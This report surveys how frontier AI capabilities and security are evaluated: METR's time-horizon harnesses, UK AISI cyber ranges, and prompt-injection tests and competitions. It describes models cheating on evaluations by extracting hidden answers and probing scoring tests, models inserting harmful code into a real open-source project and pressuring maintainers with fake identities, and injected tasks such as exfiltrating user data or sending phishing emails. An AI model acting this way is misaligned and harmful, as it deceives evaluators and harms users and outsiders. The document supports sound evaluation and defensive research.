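METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting for every model, but chooses from a small set of reusable harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In the Triframe scaffold, before each step, one copy of the model generates strategic advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

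METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Its preliminary results suggest that each model does better with the harness METR used for it than with the other. Using ReAct for both would probably have understated GPT-5's performance more than Opus 4.5's, while using Triframe for both would have disadvantaged Opus 4.5. Allowing a few harnesses reduces this problem but makes the comparison less simple, since the two models no longer face identical conditions.

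### METR's harnesses against the developers' own

Most programmers use neither ReAct nor Triframe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay, argues that much of the recent progress in real work came from Claude Code and Codex, the model developers' own coding tools, and that METR missed it by not testing models inside them. METR had, however, tried both tools with several models in 2025. In February 2026 it published a more careful comparison, which measured time horizons for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared them with those from its own harnesses.

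Neither difference was statistically significant. METR used bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling its data at random and recalculating the result to see how much it varied. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these recalculations, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its time horizon.

Some of the failures may explain why the commercial tools did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. In a task that allowed a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers. METR notes that people mostly use these tools interactively and check in on the work, whereas its tests leave the model to work alone.

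METR's comparison left out GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, though METR doubted that using it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still matter to anyone who used the horizon as a safety limit. Both models tested date from 2025, so the lack of a clear difference for them is weak evidence about later models. Replacing the generic harness with the developer's own memory features greatly changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but replacing it with the developer's whole coding tool made no clear difference on METR's software tasks. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a product's harness will or won't outperform a generic one.

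### Keeping results comparable when the test changes

Fixed protocols eventually need revision, and each revision can make new results harder to compare with older ones. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which had a larger set of tasks, and moved its testing to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR then re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models with earlier results. It left out others because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed major changes to the harness, or had been far from the frontier when they came out.

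The new estimates mostly fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test because the intervals are wide. METR estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. Since every model attempts the same tasks, METR can often be more confident that one model is ahead of another than about either model's horizon.

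In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An evaluator who has kept the data from old test runs can apply such a correction without repeating them. Changing the tasks or the harness takes more work, because the only reliable way to connect the old and new series is to run some of the same models in both.

Such a re-run doesn't help when the tasks are too easy for the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR had too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability. The fixed tasks could still show that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors, but not by how much.

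### When models cheat

A model can also get credit for a task without doing it. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. GPT-5.4's results initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers found that some apparent successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR accounted for this.

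GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work with hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. METR's June 2026 estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks.

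The model, tasks and harness were the same in all three calculations. METR could preserve comparability by applying its normal rule, but the 11.3-hour estimate would still be hard to interpret, because a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. If two models are equally skilled, the rule gives a shorter horizon to the one more inclined to cheat. Undetected cheating lengthens a model's horizon. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the harness may also affect the result this way.

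METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It therefore relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Evaluations since then have drawn on other measures. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. It had access to the model for ten business days. In November, METR described progress at Anthropic using the company's version of a broad benchmark index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, quotes the result that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Later that month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*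 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study by other researchers, tests the model without letting it write out its reasoning and puts its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This doesn't show that Astra is weaker than Sol, whose horizon METR put at 11.3 hours, because the tasks differ and Astra normally relies on written reasoning.

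### Ranking models and judging danger

A fixed harness can rank two models correctly while understating both. Astra beats Sol on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, and almost certainly would with each model's memory features switched on. But those features added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's best score on the Semi-Private ones. Sol's relative gain was larger because its score nearly tripled, while Astra had little room left to improve. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ, but there is no sign of a fixed number of points that evaluators could add to correct every Standard score.

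The harness's effect on scores matters more for decisions about danger than for rankings. Suppose the games measured a dangerous skill, and a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 30% (an invented threshold). On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which would require no extra safeguards, but 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which would require them. An evaluator could correctly rank Sol below Astra and still make the wrong decision about Sol's safeguards.

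A harness that understates some models or settings much more than others can also rank them wrongly. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with no reasoning and 98.0% with low reasoning, which reverses the order, although the 1.3-point gap is small enough to be chance. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have been badly wrong about how the two settings perform with the Provider Adapter. Token budgets can similarly affect rankings on cyber tests, where some models make better use of a larger budget than others.

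In a misuse test, the attacker chooses the harness. Attackers may have the developer's memory features by default, and they can add their own tools. A fixed test therefore needs at least one harness that resembles what they would use, even if another gives a cleaner comparison between companies. OpenAI recommends Codex as a minimum for its own models. Codex would cover the ordinary product but not an attacker's improvements to it.

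Cheating also means something different when an evaluation tests hacking ability. If a model breaks into the scoring system to find the answer, a comparison of programming ability can reasonably count the run as a failure, because the model has not solved the assigned task. But the model has still found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. An evaluator testing for hacking who recorded only the failure would discard direct evidence of that ability, and might have no other task that would reveal it.

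## Cyber-attack ranges at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has models try to break into computers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that testers can attack without harming anyone. AISI chooses the network and the attacker's goal in advance and gives every model similar tools. It leaves the method of attack to the model and allows a far larger token budget than most evaluations do.

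AISI had earlier relied on capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represent the monitoring that real networks have. They also test one skill at a time, while an intruder has to get through many steps in a row. A small gain in reliability at each step can make a large difference to a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds independently 96.3% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 30% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers can retry a failed step.

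### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to the news site The Decoder. The model starts without passwords or other credentials. It has to explore the network, find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it can copy sensitive data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

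AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A run that falls short gets partial credit for the share of steps it completed (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The model gets feedback on whether it has finished the whole attack, but not on partial progress. It works in a simple ReAct harness with compaction and standard security tools.

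In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two averages therefore comes from the three completed runs.

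AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few attempts.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
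| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

A single success shows that a model can complete the attack. Ten attempts are also enough to make a true completion rate of 5% implausible for any of the last three entries, but too few to rank them. Two equally capable checkpoints, each with a true completion rate of 45%, would differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time in ten attempts each. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, but the intervals are so wide that a change of that size matters little.

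Better evidence for the later checkpoint comes from "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The earlier checkpoint never finished it, while the later one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned against concluding from the earlier failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. When a range's steps must be completed in order, failure at an early step leaves the later skills untested.

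### How the budget changes the score

AISI stops each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. It records when the model makes each advance, so it can also work out from a single run what the score would have been at any smaller limit. With the harness held constant, the success rate S(m, e, t) can therefore be plotted against the token budget.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for the checkpoint that succeeded in 6 of 10 longer attempts. Ten of these short runs would have used as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but none would have lasted long enough to finish.

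A budget of 100 million tokens was too small to find most models' limits. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving when its runs ended. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models, including the later checkpoint, and counted a model's curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five were still rising faster than that at the token limit. Of the other two, the later Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one, apparently because Sonnet could not complete the later steps.

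A score from a curve that is still rising therefore measures performance at one token budget, not the model's limit. A flat curve is stronger evidence of a limit, but only for the harness used. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple set-up and say that other tools or ways of using the tokens might achieve more.

AISI saw a similar pattern in its capture-the-flag tasks, which it studied with Irregular, a security company. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's account of that work, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, however, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain beyond the usual budget. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most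 where a model can check its own work, and a model carrying out a cyber-attack can usually tell whether an intrusion has worked.

AISI still uses a low limit, 2.5 million tokens per task, to track progress on capture-the-flag tasks. It measures this progress by estimating time horizons, as METR does for software tasks. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the test usable for comparing models from different years, much as ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness does.

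That choice gives a misleading picture of how much models can do and how fast they are improving. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve new tasks. This would give evaluators a reason to stop other than running out of money, although a model might still solve new tasks at a budget they hadn't tried.

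### Cost per success

An attacker with enough money can also repeat a failed attack. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, at an expected cost of c/p. Irregular proposed using this cost per success to judge whether an attack would be worth paying for. Evaluators estimate it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

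Suppose one attempt at The Last Ones costs $100 (an invented price). A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an estimated cost per success of $333. The interval for its success rate is wide, so the true cost could be anywhere from roughly $170 to $900. The calculation also holds only if a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. In a company, an alert security team might close the route after the first attempt.

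The token budget affects both c and p. With a very small budget, the model rarely succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, the attacker pays for long runs that continue after the model has made a mistake it can't recover from. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew on subsets of difficult tasks, and AISI recommends looking for the lowest point when choosing a budget.

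That advice suits someone who wants successes at the lowest price, but it can lead a safety evaluator to stop too early. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It reports an average cost of about $10 for a run with the larger token limit. The table is based on the assumptions that cost is proportional to the token limit and that each doubling of the limit adds the same amount to the success rate.

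| Token budget | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8 |
| 10 million | $2 | 17.5% | $11 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

The smallest budget gives the lowest cost per success because its successes come from the easiest tasks. An evaluator who chose it for that reason would report a success rate of 5% for a model that can reach at least 30%. A criminal who wants to enter a particular network cannot substitute an easier one, and on The Last Ones no number of 10-million-token runs would have produced a success. Evaluators who use cost per success should therefore calculate it for each important task and report the success rate alongside it.

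### A protocol for open-ended elicitation

A larger budget is the simplest way to improve a model's performance. Specialists can also change the prompts, tools and harness, but outsiders then have trouble judging how well they did it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist meant to make such work more rigorous and easier to reproduce. The paper cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. For the four specialists who spent two weeks on 50 servers, the checklist would work roughly as follows.

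1. They establish a baseline with the original prompt and harness, which broke into 12 servers. Any later gain has something definite to improve on.
2. They decide what kind of analysis they will run, which makes it harder to choose whichever comparison later looks best.
3. They run a small pilot to find faults in the set-up before spending most of the budget.
4. They hold out some of the servers for the final measurement. They also consider whether these differ so much from the servers used for development that a method tuned on one group might fail on the other.
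5. During development, they look at how the model fails and fix gross errors, such as a model that never uses its scanning tool. They continue until they have exhausted the prompting techniques that might help.
6. They record the results in a standard format, including the methods that did not work.

The record of failed methods is especially useful when a team reports that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Such a report means little without a list of what the team tried, which lets another evaluator repeat the attempts, notice an obvious omission or try something new. Keeping this record doesn't limit which methods the specialists can use.

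AISI created the checklist for its own researchers, so outsiders benefit only if it publishes the records. Ordinary benchmark reports often leave out much simpler information, such as the token limit, which McFadyen and colleagues found missing from 42 of the 61 published sources they reviewed. A checklist also can't show how inventive the specialists were, and AISI treats its guidance on the more creative parts of the work as evolving norms.

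AISI also varies the amount of elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, specialist knowledge and computing power. Results at several levels of elicitation would be more useful than a single maximum for deciding which attackers a developer needs to worry about.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planted route

AISI can count steps in The Last Ones because the designers planned a route through the network. AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", has no planned route, so the model must work out how to reach its objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has stronger protections than The Last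 Ones, including automated security software on its machines. The model succeeds if it gains administrative control of the research systems.

AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The 95% interval for each Astra model's success rate has a lower bound of about 75%.

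GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because every completed run succeeded, these figures are also rough estimates of the cost per success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, which was unusually high a few months earlier, would have stopped at least half of its successful runs before they finished.

Easier tests had shown much less difference between these generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of Irregular's individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result because the two evaluators used different targets, and Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. It had no security team to respond to alarms, AISI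 had switched off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

Active defenders could greatly affect the results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark with several ranges, found that the models it tested often triggered decoy systems and left warning signs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the Zero Energy results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI's results are therefore a lower bound on what the Astra models can do against this network, but not against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

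A mistake in the test also made the models' job easier. AISI had meant them to break in through the outer machines first, but a faulty router setting let them reach protected internal services from the start. The models still had no credentials and had to take over the research systems, so their success is strong evidence about what they can do once inside, but weak evidence about whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

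### New routes to a fixed goal

Zero Energy shows that an evaluation with a fixed goal can reveal methods its designers did not include. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI says it had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. A step-by-step list could not have covered all of it, but AISI could still score the result because it had defined success by the final objective.

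The same definition limits how much the range can show about new goals. A run ends once the model controls the research systems. A criminal with that control might demand a ransom, secretly alter the company's experimental data or sell access to a rival, but the task gives the model no reason to attempt these.

Models can also pursue the assigned goal in ways that harm people outside the test. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that two of the models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of those runs. They tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainers to accept it. The models were trying to solve the challenge, but a score based only on completion would not have recorded these actions.

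AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This protects outsiders, but it also rules out attacks through another company's software or staff, which a real attacker could try.

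## Agent hijacking tests and public attack competitions

In agent hijacking, an attacker makes an AI agent act against its user by hiding instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in most misuse tests. Agents are vulnerable because they usually receive trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, with no firm boundary between them.

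The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a hijacking test in January 2025. Institute staff tried both known and newly developed attacks on the same model, so the test shows unusually clearly how much a fixed set of attacks can understate the danger.

### The AgentDojo scenarios

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a legitimate user task, such as summarising unread emails, with a malicious "injection task", such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The cases are set in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging app Slack.

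*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's software checks the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved, so no AI judge has to interpret what happened. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task openly, as an ordinary request, to test whether it can do the task, because an agent that simply lacks the ability could otherwise appear secure.

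AgentDojo comes with its own attacks. Running them unchanged against every model is a fixed protocol with static attacks. Researchers can also add their own attacks to the framework, as CAISI did.

### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from AISI to develop new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office setting and tested them on a held-out set, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

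The model was the same in both measurements, so the increase came from the attacks. The held-out tasks make it unlikely that the testers had only found wording that suited a few emails. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only in the office setting. An evaluator who used only AgentDojo's own attacks would have correctly found that the upgraded model resisted them better than its predecessor did, but would have badly underestimated how vulnerable it was to an attacker who studied it.

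The testers held out user tasks, so their result shows only that the attacks carried over to new user tasks. CAISI tested new harms separately by adding three kinds of injection task. The agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer; send large amounts of the user's data to a stranger; or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to do all three. The original scenarios had not covered these risks, so even a perfect score on them would have given no evidence about how the agent would handle the new tasks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the published version of this work, also fixes bugs in the original and drops some low-quality tasks.

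CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. In about a fifth of cases, averaged over the five tasks, all 25 attempts failed, which would almost never happen if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. Repetition therefore helped the attacker in only some cases.

The average also combined tasks of very different severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore suggests looking at each task's success rate as well as the average. The file theft had a low success rate, but one success could do far more damage than a harmless email. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could also do serious damage, because it could let the attacker launch other cyber-attacks.

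### Results for newer models and defences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the 81% does not indicate how vulnerable current models are. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found a difference between static and adaptive attacks when it tested two defences that change how an agent's prompt presents trusted and untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

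More recent models do much better in absolute terms. VentureBeat reports that an automated adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, a security company, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment with reasoning switched on. Additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. On a fixed set of attacks, 0.5% of single attempts against the same model succeeded, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The scenarios differ, so these figures only roughly indicate how much adaptation still helps attackers.

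### The 2025 competition

CAISI's exercise depended on a small group of specialists, but a public competition can recruit many more attackers and pay them for results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest with 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. Gray Swan hosted it in March and April 2025, and AISI and several AI developers sponsored it.

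The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a goal and criteria for success. In one, participants had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to make a sales agent charge ten times the legal maximum for insulin. Participants could attack by typing into the chat as the user or by planting instructions in outside data. Zou and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded nearly five times as often as chat attacks.

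Almost 2,000 people took part and produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of attempts. According to Gray Swan, the success rate for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%. But participants succeeded against every model on every type of harmful behaviour they targeted, so the organisers could also report a 100% success rate by counting targets instead of attempts.

The prize pool was $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt. Many participants must have had other reasons to enter, such as enjoyment or reputation. One of the leading competitors became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan. The prizes rewarded speed and being first to break a model as well as total successes, which gave people some reason to try targets no one had broken yet.

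### The second competition

Gray Swan held a later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which dealt only with hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same contest. It gives rounder figures, with more than 250,000 attempts and over 400 participants, but the host, the 13 models and the three kinds of agent match. CAISI also says it helped publish the paper, which lists CAISI staff among its authors.

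Success was harder to achieve than in CAISI's own test. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final reply that did not reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other requirements in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%, the highest in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%.

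Participants found at least one successful attack against every model. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of their attempts succeeded, and those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. A user deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job would learn more from these scenario counts than from the success rate.

The contest supports a rough ranking of the models. The organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, and most models faced 130 to 160 people. But participants could divide their time as they liked, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is more trustworthy than the small gaps between neighbouring models.

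One participant can also greatly affect what an open protocol finds. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of these each came from a single person, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the organisers might have missed a weakness that many of the models shared.

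When the contest ended, the number of successful attacks on most of the models was still rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers rarely have. But a more skilled or persistent attacker with the same information might well have done better, so the rates are not an upper bound in every respect. The organisers had also asked developers to turn off any extra filters, so the results apply to the models and not to the products people use.

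### Why the competition rates are not comparable with 81%

CAISI's 81% success rate and the contest's rates of 0.5% to 8.5% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that agents became harder to hijack. CAISI tested one finished attack on new tasks, while the contest counted every attempt, including failed drafts and beginners' attempts. If a participant tried 99 drafts that failed and a hundredth that worked, the contest's success rate for that participant would be 1%. If the hundredth attack then worked in 81% of new cases, CAISI's method would give 81% for the same person and the same model.

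The models, scenarios and definition of success also changed. CAISI, for instance, did not require a successful attack to stay hidden from the user. A very secure model and a very vulnerable one could therefore get similar scores if an evaluator tested each with a different method.

Dziemian and colleagues made a somewhat closer comparison by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks against the contest's models. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model. Those that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Many attacks failed when rerun against the model they had originally beaten, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

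### How open attacks become fixed tests

Both competitions turned successful attacks into fixed test items. After the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues applied a stricter judge and selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and harmful behaviour. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark had 4,700 attacks, which evaluators could run unchanged on each new model. Zou and colleagues ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, and most models produced nearly every harmful behaviour within 10 attempts.

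The benchmark became much less effective as newer models arrived. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark from late 2025, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, covers Claude Mythos Preview on ART. By summer 2026, a new benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios had replaced ART. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that ART was replaced because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it.

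| Fixed set of attacks | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| ART, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | Near zero within 100 |
| Replacement for ART, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Replacement for ART, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Replacement for ART, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

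The replacement test still distinguishes between developers, because a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. It may soon stop distinguishing between Anthropic's models. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) lists tests becoming outdated as one of the core problems in testing the security of AI agents.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) calls it natural to train a new model on attacks that worked against earlier ones, but warns that the model may not resist unfamiliar attacks, even in the same scenario. If known attacks succeed less often against a new model, it could therefore be more secure in general, or its developer could have fixed only the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

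There is some evidence of general improvement. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The comparison favours the newer model because participants had written some of the attacks against 2.5 Pro and none against 3 Pro. But at most 369 were written against 2.5 Pro, too few to account for half of the difference.

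The fixed sets become a weaker test over time because of how the organisers share data. After the second contest, they gave each partner company all the attacks on its own models. This lets the company repair real weaknesses, but those attacks are no longer held out from it. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the fixed set were developed against Opus 4.5. Attacks developed against the weakest models almost never worked on it, so those 44 were important for testing a successor. If Anthropic trained the successor against them, it could score very well and still be vulnerable to a new attack of similar quality.

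The organisers could withhold some successful attacks until after the next measurement, much as ASVspoof 5 withheld unfamiliar fakes. That would improve the measurement but leave known weaknesses open for longer. For the same reason, if a minimum standard is built on a fixed list of attacks, someone needs to keep renewing the list.

Gray Swan gets new attacks by repeating the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. The organisers planned new scenarios and current models for each round. The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, on agents in their production harnesses. Unlike the earlier contest, the bounty could show how well whole products resist hijacking.

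### When the human attackers begin to fail

The static attacks of earlier benchmarks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and attacks from public competitions are becoming less effective too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

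Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger automated attacker. It reliably hijacked models that had looked robust on the public tests, and every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. They tested several open-weights models and four versions of Gemini without its usual protections. The results are good evidence that a model with a low score on old attacks can still have serious weaknesses, but weaker evidence about complete products or other companies' models.

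By contrast, Anthropic reported that no attack on its own model, Opus 5, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If these were a random sample, attackers of the same ability could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios, with 95% confidence.

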